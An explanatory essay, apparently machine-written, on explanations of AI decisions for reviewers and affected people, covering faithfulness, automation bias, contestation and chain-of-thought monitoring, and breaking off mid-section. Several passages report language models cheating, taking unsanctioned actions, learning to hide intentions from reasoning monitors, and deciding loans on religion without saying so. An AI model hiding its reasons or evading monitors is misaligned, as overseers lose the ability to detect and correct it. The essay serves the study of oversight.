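# Explanations for overseers and explanations for the people affected by AI decisions

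## What an explanation does for a reviewer and for the person affected

An explanation of an AI decision is an account of why a system gave a particular output in a particular case. Banks, employers, hospitals and public agencies use AI systems to score or sort people, and many of these systems supply an explanation with the score. Two people may read it. The reviewer, such as a loan officer or welfare official, must accept, change or reject the system's recommendation. The affected person, called the "decision subject" in much of the literature, has to live with the result.

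The reviewer has to judge, usually quickly, whether the recommendation is sound. If it was wrong, the affected person needs information they can use to show that. *Two Means to an End Goal* (Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues, 2025), an interview study with 14 experts on AI regulation, distinguishes two purposes: explainability increases people's understanding of a system, while contestability lets them challenge its decisions. An explanation can help people understand a system and still be nearly useless for challenging a decision.

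### A loan refusal, from record to appeal

Suppose a bank scores loan applicants with this formula and lends only when the score is above 0.80:

score = 0.60 + 0.01 × income in thousands of euros − 0.09 × missed payments

An applicant earns 32,000 euros, and her file lists two missed payments, one of which was someone else's. Her score is 0.60 + 0.32 − 0.18 = 0.74, so the system recommends refusal. With a correct file, her score would have been 0.60 + 0.32 − 0.09 = 0.83, and the bank would have lent her the money.

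The mistake enters at the start, with the data. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) describe a lender that gets some inputs from the applicant, already holds others, and collects more from outside sources such as court judgments. Each source can introduce errors, including records belonging to someone with the same name, and the applicant typically knows only the entries she made herself. The US National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2026) lists "mixed files", which contain other people's information, among the common faults of American credit reports. It cites a Federal Trade Commission study, more than a decade old, in which one consumer in five had a verified error in their report and one in 20 had a serious one.

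The model then turns the two numbers into a score of 0.74, which is correct for those numbers, but the file is wrong. Software adds an explanation, "refused because of missed payments and modest income". The loan officer sees the file, the score and that sentence. Both reasons match the file and are ones any lender would expect, so the officer approves the refusal. The bank sends the applicant a notice with the same sentence, and perhaps adds that an income just over 38,000 would have been enough. That is also true, because the score at exactly 38,000 is 0.80 and the bank requires more than that. The applicant remembers one missed instalment and knows her salary is modest, so nothing in the notice seems odd to her. She can appeal, but she would have to know what to challenge.

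The bank has told her nothing false. But it would send the same two statements to an applicant who had missed two payments, so no one can use them to tell the two cases apart. More detail about the formula would not change this. To find the error, someone has to compare the file, which the bank holds, with the applicant's knowledge of what she paid.

### Attributions, counterfactuals and chains of thought

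The sentence about missed payments and income is a rough feature attribution, an explanation that assigns each input a share of the output. Feature attributions are post-hoc explanations, meaning that a separate method, or a further request to the model, produces them after the output exists. LIME and SHAP are common methods. LIME, as Freiesleben and colleagues define it, samples invented inputs close to the real one, collects the model's outputs for them and fits a linear approximation to the results. The bank's formula is already linear, so LIME would recover the weights 0.01 and −0.09. SHAP divides up the gap between one person's score and a baseline, usually an average. If the average applicant earns 40,000 and has one missed payment, the baseline is 0.91 and the gap is −0.17, of which income accounts for −0.08 and missed payments for −0.09. That −0.09 is the effect of the stranger's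 missed payment, but it is correctly computed and nothing on the officer's screen distinguishes it from the other numbers.

A counterfactual explanation states which change to the inputs would have changed the decision. The remark about an income just over 38,000 is one, but a single decision has many. "One missed payment instead of two would have sufficed" is equally true, and it would have shown the applicant that her record was wrong, because she knows that she missed only one. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, discuss a similar case, in which a bank refuses a woman a mortgage because of a wrong debt-to-income ratio. The right counterfactual would expose the mistake, but nothing ensures that she receives that one. They propose the more direct remedy of showing her the record and asking whether it is correct. Software that picks counterfactuals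 as advice may even omit the useful one, because it selects changes that a person can still make, and nobody can undo a missed payment.

A language model can also give its own account through its chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before its answer. If the bank had a language model read whole files, this text might discuss the two missed payments and the salary before concluding with a refusal. It would read like a careful officer's memo with the same error in it. Readers often see something further removed from the model's computation than this text. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, distinguish four levels of access: the model's internal computation, the raw reasoning text, a summary or filtered version of it, and the explanation shown in an interface or report. A summary can drop hedges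 and self-corrections that a checker would want to see, or make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. Li and colleagues ran experiments only on internal computation and raw text, so their concern about summaries is reasonable but not yet supported by measurements.

### Faithful, plausible, persuasive, informative

People use several easily confused words to praise explanations. One is "faithful", which means that the explanation gives the actual cause of the model's output. Anyone can check this for a formula with two terms. Nobody can directly observe the decision process in a large model, so researchers rely on indirect tests. How to validate those tests remains an open problem, according to the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026).

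A plausible explanation seems reasonable to its reader, whether or not it is faithful. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) treats "plausibility" and "persuasiveness" as two names for being convincing about a prediction, even if the model was wrong. It helps to separate them, because plausibility is a reader's impression, whereas a persuasive explanation makes readers more likely to accept an output, right or wrong. An informative explanation helps readers tell right outputs from wrong ones. By these definitions, the bank's sentence is faithful, plausible and probably persuasive, but not at all informative for the loan officer.

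An explanation can also be informative without being faithful. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) describes a hypothetical system that highlights parts of a text as the grounds for its output. It highlights random meaningful words when the output is correct and random punctuation marks when the output is wrong. Users would do better with this system because highlighted punctuation would look silly and make them distrust the output, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer.

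A reviewer could also work with the invented system, because a reviewer needs only a signal that something is off, but the affected person could do nothing with it. Someone who appeals has to challenge the grounds for the decision, and if the stated grounds were never the real ones, even a perfect rebuttal leaves the decision standing. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a similar problem in court, where a judge mistakes a plausible but unfaithful explanation of a reoffending prediction for the model's real reasoning. They think this may be the worst case of all.

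An explanation can persuade people without informing them. In experiments with arguments written by language models, *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that people's reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as their reliance on right ones.

### What each reader has to work with

The loan officer knows the file and the score, has seen many other files, and has some sense of how often the system errs. The applicant knows her own life but not the formula or the threshold, and she may not know that a model was involved. In Britain, the Home Office uses a tool called IPIC to recommend migrants for immigration decisions and enforcement. Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment* reports, after a year of freedom of information requests, that the department does not tell the migrants about it. The campaign group also notes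 that thousands of people have already appeared in immigration records with a wrong name, photograph or immigration status, mistakes that they would have been best placed to spot.

Employers often leave reviewers little time to check decisions. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), gives examples. Polish job centres used an algorithm from 2014 to 2019 to sort unemployed people into three categories. Advisers were formally allowed to override it, but they had excessive workloads and little training, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. Under Robodebt, an Australian scheme that issued automated welfare debt notices from 2016 to 2019, performance targets rewarded the number of notices issued, and many staff passed them on without proper review. Automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice or miss what it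 fails to flag despite evidence to the contrary, would be likely in these conditions. A reviewer under such pressure could easily accept a short explanation that sounds sensible.

The affected person usually has more time than a reviewer but fewer resources. In February 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the US federal regulator, began telling visitors to its website that they are legally required to dispute a credit-file error with the credit bureau first and wait 45 days before complaining to the regulator, Money reported. The company then has up to 60 days to give a final response, according to ProPublica. A consumer who follows the instructions may therefore wait about 105 days, by which time the flat or the loan has probably gone. The complaint may also fail. ProPublica found that Experian, one of the three big bureaus, resolved nearly 20% of complaints in the consumer's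 favour in 2024 and under 1% in 2025. Those figures do not show how many complaints were justified, but that share seems unlikely to have fallen twentyfold in a year.

The burden of proof tends to fall on whoever disagrees with an AI system. Huang and Grote point out that a person who contests a decision has to detect the error in it. A reviewer can face a milder form of this burden. Privacy International found that Home Office officials must give an explanation when they reject an IPIC recommendation but not when they accept it. A rejection also stays open to change for longer than an acceptance, so accepting is less work for an official with a backlog.

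A false acceptance occurs when a reviewer accepts a wrong recommendation, which in the loan example means a wrong *refusal*. The applicant loses the loan. The bank loses the interest on one good customer and will probably never find out, because an applicant who gets no loan has no chance to repay it. If the officer had overridden the system and the borrower had then defaulted, the bank's books would show the loss next to the officer's name. So the mistake that the explanation makes easy is also the one that harms the reviewer least. The EDPS briefing mentions a study by the European Commission's research centre, with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending, in which employees tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness, whether or not anyone had spelled those interests out. They need not have been callous to do this, since the company employed them.

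### Defending the system, changing oneself, changing the decision

When a bank tells the applicant that its model is accurate, it may not be answering her question. Huang and Grote separate three purposes that explanations serve. One, which they call justification, concerns the use of the model as a whole, for everyone it might score. It covers whether the model is reliable, whether it treats groups fairly, and whether an institution may legitimately use it. The developers and the institution are responsible for justifying the model, and experts do the work, since a layperson cannot be expected to run a validation study. Even if the invented formula passed every such test, it would still have refused this applicant, because the fault is in her file.

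Recourse means accepting the present decision as correct and changing one's circumstances so that a future decision is favourable. It assumes a cooperative setting, in which the bank explains its rules honestly and the applicant plans around them. The remark about an income just over 38,000 is a recourse explanation. Such explanations are often valuable, but this one is bad advice for this applicant because she would have to earn over 6,000 euros a year more to get a loan she already qualifies for.

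Contestation means challenging a past decision as wrong in order to have it reversed. According to Freiesleben and colleagues, recourse presumes that the decision is valid, while contestation presumes that it may not be. Huang and Grote observe that this makes the setting adversarial, since an institution may prefer that nobody finds an error that could bring embarrassment and liability. One possible ground for contesting a decision is a wrong entry in the person's file. Another is predictive multiplicity, where several equally well-supported models give different answers about the same person. A correct statement of the model's reasons is not itself a sufficient ground.

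Having a human reviewer does not make the challenge easier. Huang and Grote assume full automation because a human decision-maker would complicate their analysis. The applicant would then need to know both what the model recommended and what the officer did with the recommendation, because the officer might have corrected a bad score or misused a good one.

### Overseers who read a model's reasoning

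"Overseer" is a wider term than "reviewer" and covers anyone charged with checking an AI system, including a case reviewer, an auditor, or a developer or monitoring model that reads a model's reasoning. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, divide human oversight into a real-time layer, where people correct individual outputs; a systemic layer, where developers watch aggregate behaviour and retrain or redesign the system; and a compliance layer for regulations and contracts. A sentence about one applicant's missed payments helps a loan officer a little, but it hardly helps a developer who wants to know whether faulty records are leading to hundreds of rejections.

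Developers of language models also read chains of thought, during training and use, to notice when a model is cheating on a task or taking unauthorised actions. Monitorability is how well an overseer can predict properties of a model's behaviour by reading its chain of thought. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) distinguishes this from faithfulness and assesses whether a human can follow the text and whether it contains all the reasoning that the output required. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) illustrates why monitorability matters with an incident of unsanctioned activity by AI agents involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI said afterwards that its chain-of-thought monitoring would probably have caught the activity if it had been running.

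The loan officer and the person who reads a model's reasoning both read an account that a machine produced, and a plausible account can lead either of them to let through something they should have stopped. But they have different roles in the process. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, call a human whose approval the process requires a "gate", and a human who can step in but doesn't have to a "switch". The loan officer is a gate, while a developer who watches a model at work is a switch. A developer who reads last week's logs can change only what the system does from now on, which does little for the applicant, whose interest is in the decision already made.

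The officer also usually reads a post-hoc explanation of a score, whereas a chain of thought comes before the answer and may help produce it, so it may be evidence of what caused the answer. The reader of a chain of thought can also be another model. A monitoring model has no manager who discourages overrides, and findings from experiments on busy officials can't be applied to it without further evidence. Finally, oversight can change the reasoning being read, whereas the bank's formula will keep giving 0.74 whatever the officer thinks of it. Davies and Bearman warn that if developers penalise particular content in the reasoning during training, the model may learn to hide its intentions without changing its behaviour.

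## How explanations change a reviewer's decisions

Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. A commission error occurs when a reviewer accepts a wrong output without examining it critically. An omission error occurs when a reviewer misses a problem because the system did not flag it. The loan officer in the bank example made both errors by approving a wrong refusal and overlooking the stranger's missed payment, which the system had not flagged.

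Explanations are mostly relevant to commission errors, because they accompany outputs, and when a system raises no alert, there is usually nothing to explain. Explanations might also make omissions more likely if reviewers treat the factors mentioned as a complete list of what to check. Most experiments could not detect this effect, because they attach a recommendation to every case and count how often people follow it.

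Researchers have proposed several causes of automation bias. One is limited attention. When a task demands more time or mental capacity than people have, they may accept the output without verifying it (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*). Another is the effort of checking, since looking up a payment history takes longer than clicking "approve". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the human preference for mental shortcuts a strong predictor of automation bias. People may also believe the system is better than they are. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) describes automation bias as a tendency to regard automated suggestions as infallible, and cites older research in which people sided with a machine when they trusted it more than themselves.

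The effect of an explanation depends on why reviewers defer to the system. If they defer because they think the system is superior, a fluent explanation may strengthen that belief. If they defer because checking is tedious, an explanation could make checking easier or give them an excuse to skip it.

Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI system's estimate. The experts did half of the images under time pressure. The AI improved their average performance, but experts replaced their own correct estimate with the AI's wrong one at a rate of about 7%. Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, but it made the final answers less accurate. More experienced experts relied on the AI less.

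Because the experts had answered before seeing the advice, the researchers could tell when it turned a correct judgement into a wrong one. Most studies only count how often people accept wrong advice, and that count includes people who would have made the same mistake without the advice.

### Acceptance of right and wrong recommendations

Let h be the share of right recommendations that a reviewer accepts, and let f, the false acceptance rate, be the share of wrong ones the reviewer accepts. The difference h − f measures how far acceptance depends on whether the recommendation is right. It is 100 percentage points for a reviewer who accepts every right recommendation and no wrong ones, and zero for a reviewer who approves everything.

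In a hypothetical example, a system makes 100 recommendations, 80 right and 20 wrong, and a reviewer handles them with and without explanations.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted, out of 80 | 60 | 72 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted, out of 20 | 10 | 16 |
| h | 75% | 90% |
| f | 50% | 80% |
| h − f | 25 points | 10 points |
| Correct final decisions, out of 100 | 70 | 76 |

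A decision is correct if the reviewer accepts a right recommendation or rejects a wrong one, so explanations raise the number of correct decisions from 60 + 10 = 70 to 72 + 4 = 76. They also raise the number of wrong recommendations the reviewer accepts from 10 to 16. If the recommendation about a person is wrong, the chance that the reviewer will stop it falls from one in two to one in five. A bank that looked only at the total number of correct decisions would miss this and conclude that the explanations work.

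The total improves because most recommendations are right. If p is the share of right recommendations, then

accuracy = p × h + (1 − p) × (1 − f)

and these explanations change accuracy by 0.15p − 0.30(1 − p). That is positive whenever p is above two thirds. With a system that is right half the time, the same reviewer with the same explanations would fall from 62.5% to 55%. With one that is right 95% of the time, accuracy would rise by almost 13 points, although the reviewer would be just as bad at catching errors as in the table. So the better the system, the more an accuracy figure flatters explanations that merely persuade. In the table, a reviewer who approved all 100 recommendations unread would score 80, which is better than 70 or 76. If overall accuracy were all that mattered, the bank would not need the reviewer.

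Both f and h matter. The reviewer rejected 20 right recommendations without explanations and only 8 with them. If those were recommendations to lend, 12 more people got the loan they should have had. Whether this is worth six more false acceptances depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does and to whom. We can't decide that from h − f, because it gives the two rates equal weight.

An institution usually can't calculate f from its own records, because it can count how often its reviewers override the system but often never learns which recommendations were wrong. Experimenters avoid this problem by using cases with known answers and inserting the errors themselves.

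### Language models that justify their answers

The worry that explanations raise h and f together is not new. *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021) became a standard reference for the finding that people accept more of an AI's answers when it explains them, whether or not the answers are right. Language models have made the question more pressing because they produce fluent supporting text by default.

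Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, asked 308 people difficult factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Each participant saw answers from a fictitious language model called Theta, which was right half the time. Some answers came alone, and others with an explanation, links to sources, or both. The researchers produced the explanations by asking ChatGPT why a given answer was correct, for both the right and the wrong answer to every question. The explanations therefore justified a given answer and did not describe how a model had reached it.

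In the terms used above, their results were as follows.

| What participants saw | h | f | h − f |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 points |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 points |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 points |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 points |

The values are negative because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong, so the wrong answers sounded more likely than the right ones.

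The paper's main finding about explanations is that they raised agreement with both right and wrong answers. Agreement rose by 11 points for right answers and by under 5 for wrong ones, so h − f did not fall. This is a milder result than in the invented example or in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*. Kim and colleagues do not report the difference between the two increases as statistically significant, so it would be rash to conclude that the explanations helped people tell right answers from wrong ones.

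In the same experiment, however, participants rated the justification for wrong answers almost exactly as highly as for right ones (5.51 and 5.52 on a seven-point scale). When a wrong answer came without an explanation or sources, 65% said they were likely to ask a follow-up question, compared with 28% when it came with an explanation. A reviewer who stops asking questions after reading an explanation is unlikely to discover, for example, that a file contains someone else's debt.

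Sources helped more than explanations, raising participants' agreement with the model's right answers and lowering it with wrong ones. But the links were real and mostly accurate, and invented or irrelevant links might have only made the answers look more credible. Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a link. When the model was wrong, participants who clicked got 37% of the answers right, compared with 24% of those who had links but ignored them. Some of that gap may be due to other differences between the people who chose to click and those who didn't.

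Participants were also less likely to agree with a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself (69.7%) than when the explanation was consistent (83.3%). The wrong answer about Brazil, for example, came with population figures that put the country's share at about half. Only three of the 12 wrong explanations contained contradictions, and the researchers had not planted them, so those three questions may have differed from the rest in other ways. Still, the result gives some support to Li and colleagues' concern about tidied-up summaries of a model's reasoning.

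A more recent experiment, reported in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), used questions on which OpenAI's GPT-5-mini had low confidence, where a human check should be most valuable. The questions covered reading comprehension, science, factual search and the detection of deceptive AI behaviour. Some participants worked without AI suggestions, while others saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. The researchers then split 122 test questions by whether the model had been right.

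On the 46 questions the model got right, this help raised human accuracy from 43.5% to 60.9%. On the 76 it got wrong, accuracy went from 19.3% to 24.6%, a change that could easily be due to chance. Participants adopted the model's suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong.

Xu and colleagues interpret this as overreliance. The 61% figure supports that interpretation, but the difference in accuracy gains is weaker evidence, because any hint helps more when it is correct. When the model was wrong, participants did no worse than people working without its suggestions. The experiment also cannot isolate the effect of explanations, because nobody saw the two answers without explanations. It does show that offering a second option doesn't guarantee scrutiny, since people tended to fix on the first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second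 was correct.

### Biased advice in hiring and lending

Answering general-knowledge questions is very different from deciding who gets a job or a loan. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre studied these decisions in an experiment with 1,411 hiring and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, reported in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024). Each professional made 12 choices, each between two applicants. The applicants were real people who had earlier done a timed arithmetic task and played a game that measured how much of a loan they would return. The professionals earned money according to how their chosen applicants had performed.

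The researchers assigned 460 professionals to decide alone, 474 to decide with a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and 477 to decide with a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. They told both AI groups which kind they had. The screen showed an overall grade for each applicant and a grade for each characteristic, which the researchers derived with LIME.

Both groups that received AI recommendations also saw these explanations, so the experiment tested the effect of AI advice but not the separate effect of explanations. It can still show how professionals behave when they see the reasons for a recommendation, including bad reasons. In the researchers' illustration of the generic system, for example, "male" gets two plus signs and "female" gets two minus signs.

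The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic, discriminatory one. Deciding alone, they had somewhat favoured women. This preference disappeared with the fair AI, while the generic AI led them to discriminate against women and Italians even though its interface disclosed the grounds. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's summary of the work, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

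However, the AI's advice influenced the professionals only weakly. Even when the AI had graded the first applicant in a pair two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Most of them would have earned more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore attribute the behavior to algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take advice from a machine, rather than automation bias. A weak influence can still do harm if it pushes thousands of decisions the same way.

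The EDPS briefing's remark that employees put their company's interests ahead of fairness is based on this study. That finding comes from follow-up interviews and workshops with 13 volunteers, not from the choices of all 1,411 participants. It is plausible, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the full sample size suggests.

*When Bias Backfires* (Kuhl and Bush, 2025) reports an experiment that did vary the explanations. Participants played hiring managers and chose between two candidates 20 times in each of three rounds. They received AI recommendations only in the second round and decided alone in the other two. When a man and a woman competed, the supposed AI always recommended the man in half of the groups and always the woman in the other half. Some participants saw only the recommendation, while others also saw a counterfactual explanation, such as a statement that the system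 would have recommended candidate B if B's education had been higher.

These explanations were untrue. The software picked a qualification on which the rejected candidate happened to score lower, but a higher score would not have changed the decision, because the rule was based on gender. A candidate given this explanation might go back to college without improving their chances.

Eight of the 294 participants in the final sample noticed a systematic bias in the recommendations. Average agreement with the recommendations ranged from 63% to 75% across the groups. The counterfactual explanations did not significantly change it, so they did not measurably help people resist biased advice or make them more likely to accept it.

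In the last round, people who had seen bare recommendations shifted towards the AI's bias in their own choices. People who had seen counterfactuals shifted towards the opposite bias, so those exposed to a system that favoured men now leaned towards women. Kuhl and Bush suggest that the explanations provoked resistance, perhaps because people half-consciously sensed that something was wrong. They did not test that idea, and the effect itself may not be real, since this analysis uses only 130 participants, split into four groups.

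In the earlier study *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2024), Schoeffer and colleagues asked people to match short biographies to occupations with an AI's help. Participants overrode the AI more when its explanation highlighted gendered words and less when the highlighted words looked relevant to the job. Neither kind of explanation helped them tell right recommendations from wrong ones. This suggests that the false reasons in the hiring experiment went unchallenged because they cited education, which recruiters expect to hear about.

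### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

The best evidence in favour of explanations comes from the maze experiments in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022). Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues argue that people decide whether to defer to AI by weighing the effort of checking against what they gain by being right, rather than deferring because of a fixed flaw in human thinking. Explanations fail when reading and verifying them takes about as much work as doing the task alone, as when someone must read a whole passage to check an explanation of what it says.

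Five studies with 731 people tested this. Participants had to say which of four exits led out of a maze, and a simulated AI suggested one, usually with 80% accuracy. The explanation was a highlighted line showing the AI's route, which passed through a wall when the suggestion was wrong.

The line marking the route did not measurably reduce overreliance (the rate f) in small and medium mazes, but it did in the largest ones, which had 50 × 50 cells. Solving a maze that size is slow, but checking whether a line hits a wall is fairly quick. When the researchers replaced the line with written directions ("left, up, right"), which are hard work to trace, people over-relied about as much as they did with no explanation. In an exploratory test, they coloured the route blue from the point where it broke through a wall, and overreliance fell to zero, though only 15 people saw that version.

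Participants also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent. This suggests that overreliance is not inevitable.

Other results fit this account. Xu and colleagues found that suggestions helped when they narrowed a long text to one claim that people could look up, but hurt on tedious problems, where people used them as shortcuts. The sources in Kim and colleagues' experiment also gave people something to check against.

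But a maze is unusual because the explanation contains everything a person needs to catch the error. A wrong route must cross a wall, and the wall is on the screen. The loan officer's explanation is even easier to read than a highlighted line, but it doesn't reveal the error, which is in the file, or make the file easier to check. So the account supports explanations only where the error is visible in them or where they lead the reader to independent evidence.

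Acting on a doubt also takes effort. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 2,784 participants, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites as evidence on automation bias. Participants looked at tables from company reports and judged whether a greenhouse gas emissions figure, supposedly extracted by an AI, was correct. They received no explanations. If they thought a figure was wrong, half of them only had to mark it as wrong, while the others also had to enter the correct one.

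People who had to supply the right figure made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong suggestions. The report states this accurately but omits that they also rejected fewer right suggestions. Their accuracy was 68%, against 66% for the others, and Beck and colleagues found no difference after adjusting for other factors. Having to supply the figure thus raised both h and f, much as the explanations did in the invented example, and anyone who looked only at accuracy would have missed this. The Home Office's rule on explaining rejected IPIC recommendations seems likely to have a similar effect.

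Bonuses made no consistent difference here, unlike in the maze studies. The bonus was £0.75 for the most accurate tenth of participants, which may have seemed too small or too unlikely. It may also have had little effect because participants didn't know what some mistakes looked like. They caught 82% of misspelt or invented figures, but only 31% of errors that required an understanding of the reporting rules.

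### Reviewers who reject good advice

Reviewers can also trust a system too little. Ibrahim and colleagues attribute this underreliance to overconfidence, unease about automation and memories of past errors. It also harms people, such as an applicant whom a correct system would have approved but a suspicious officer turns down. Measures against automation bias can make underreliance worse. According to Vasconcelos and colleagues, interfaces that force people to think before they accept advice have reduced reliance on correct predictions as well as incorrect ones.

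In the emissions experiment, participants with a less favourable view of AI, which the researchers had measured in a survey a week earlier, rejected more right suggestions but caught more wrong ones, and were more accurate overall. However, four of the seven scored suggestions were wrong, which favours sceptics. With a system that is right 95 times out of 100, the same attitude could easily cause more errors than it prevents. The survey also covered fewer than half of the participants, and it shows only an association, so it cannot establish that changing someone's opinion of AI would change their work.

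Laboratory studies may exaggerate automation bias. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found it and four that did not. Five of the nine used workers from Amazon's crowdsourcing platform, on tasks they had no stake in or knowledge of. The evidence was much weaker or absent when domain experts did a task that resembled their real work. The survey's explanation is that participants don't review carefully when they have nothing to gain from it.

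The pathologists and the European professionals fit this picture fairly well. The pathologists only occasionally abandoned correct answers, and the professionals ignored much of the advice they got. But experts in a study have time set aside for the task, and nobody judges them by how many cases they close, so such experiments probably underestimate f in workplaces like the overloaded Polish job centres.

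## Telling a faithful explanation from a plausible one

Someone who reads an explanation sees the case, the output and the explanation, but not the process that connects them. If two systems reach the same refusal through different processes and give the same explanation, even a careful reader can't tell them apart. Hardly anyone in Kuhl and Bush's hiring experiment noticed the bias that the false explanations concealed. A reader's approval therefore shows that an explanation is plausible, but not whether it is faithful.

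Jacovi and Goldberg argue that how convincing an explanation is should not influence researchers' assessment of its faithfulness. In *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) excluded human ratings of faithfulness on the grounds that nobody can trace how billions of parameters produce an answer. Jacovi and Goldberg also doubt that a perfectly faithful explanation will ever exist, and would rather grade faithfulness by degree. Grading by degree seems sensible, since any explanation short enough to read omits most of the computation.

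### Three tests on the loan refusal

Researchers test faithfulness by changing something and watching what happens. Suppose the bank's sentence, "refused because of missed payments and modest income", could come from any of three systems. System A is the formula from the loan example. System B looks only at the applicant's postal district. System C uses all three factors. If P is 1 for people in her district and 0 for everyone else, the scores are:

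A = 0.60 + 0.01 × income − 0.09 × missed payments

B = 0.95 − 0.21 × P

C = 0.70 + 0.01 × income − 0.09 × missed payments − 0.10 × P

All three give the applicant 0.74, and the bank lends only above 0.80.

| | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| File as it stands | 0.74, refuse | 0.74, refuse | 0.74, refuse |
| One missed payment instead of two | 0.83, lend | 0.74, refuse | 0.83, lend |
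| A different postal district | 0.74, refuse | 0.95, lend | 0.84, lend |

A removal test changes an input that is decisive according to the explanation. Removing one missed payment reverses the decision under A and C but not under B, so the explanation is unfaithful to B. It passes the test for C, even though it omits the postal district.

An insertion test adds or changes a factor that the explanation didn't cite, then checks whether the new explanation mentions it. Under C, changing the postal district reverses the decision. If the explanation still cites only payments and income, the test has shown that it omits the postal district.

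In a prediction test, someone reads the explanation and predicts the outcomes of the altered cases. This reader would expect one fewer missed payment to help and a new district to make no difference. Both predictions are right for A, one is right for C, and neither is right for B.

The sentence passes every test for system A, but A's refusal is still a mistake because one of the missed payments in the applicant's file was someone else's. The tests check whether an explanation matches the model, so they don't detect errors in the file.

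### What removal and insertion can miss

Removal tests can check explanations that highlight words in a text. The tester deletes the highlighted words and checks whether the model's confidence falls, or keeps only those words and checks whether the answer stays the same. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* notes that either change may produce an input unlike those the model normally receives. The answer may then change simply because the text is unusual.

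Removing a factor can also fail to reveal its influence. Under system A, someone with the applicant's income and four missed payments scores 0.56. Removing one missed payment raises the score to 0.65, which is still a refusal, even though the missed payments caused the refusal. For this reason, many researchers now measure the change in the score or the model's confidence as well as whether the decision changes.

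Insertion tests can find influences that readers would not suspect. In *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) asked a language model whether a description of a man sweeping the ground near a building implied that he was outdoors. The model was almost certain that the description left this open. When they added the word "greyish" to describe the building, the model became 94% confident that he was outdoors, and gave as its reason that he was sweeping the ground.

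In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to lending. They had seven language models act as loan officers on 2,500 synthetic applications. Another model proposed factors that might sway the decisions and wrote paired versions of each application. One pair differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religious affiliation. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one version, calling the ratio of debt to income an insurmountable concern, and approved the other, saying that creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. It did not cite religion in either case.

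A single pair could be chance, but across all the applications this model approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. Only 12.4% of its responses where the decision flipped cited religion. Either text would have looked like ordinary credit reasoning to a loan officer. To check the method, Arcuschin and colleagues planted 40 secret biases in a model's instructions, and their software found 34 of them.

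But an insertion test covers only the factors that somebody thinks to insert. The added sentence may also carry other information, and the researchers' quality check discarded 42% of the proposed factors for this reason. A mention is also weak evidence of disclosure, because the software counts a factor as mentioned even when the model brings it up only to dismiss it. A model that calls an applicant's heritage irrelevant and then acts on it would therefore pass the test.

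### Predicting what the model will do next

The prediction test avoids the need to guess which factor to insert. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, ran it on 18 language models with 7,000 pairs of cases, mostly from real datasets on subjects such as heart disease, income and staff turnover. The two cases in a pair were usually real records that differed in at most two features. Five other models predicted the answer to the second case from the answer to the first, once without the explanation and once with it. The researchers then calculated

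normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise accuracy from 80% to 85%, they remove a quarter of the errors, so the gain is 25%. The measured gains ranged from 11% to 37%, and every model's explanations helped on average.

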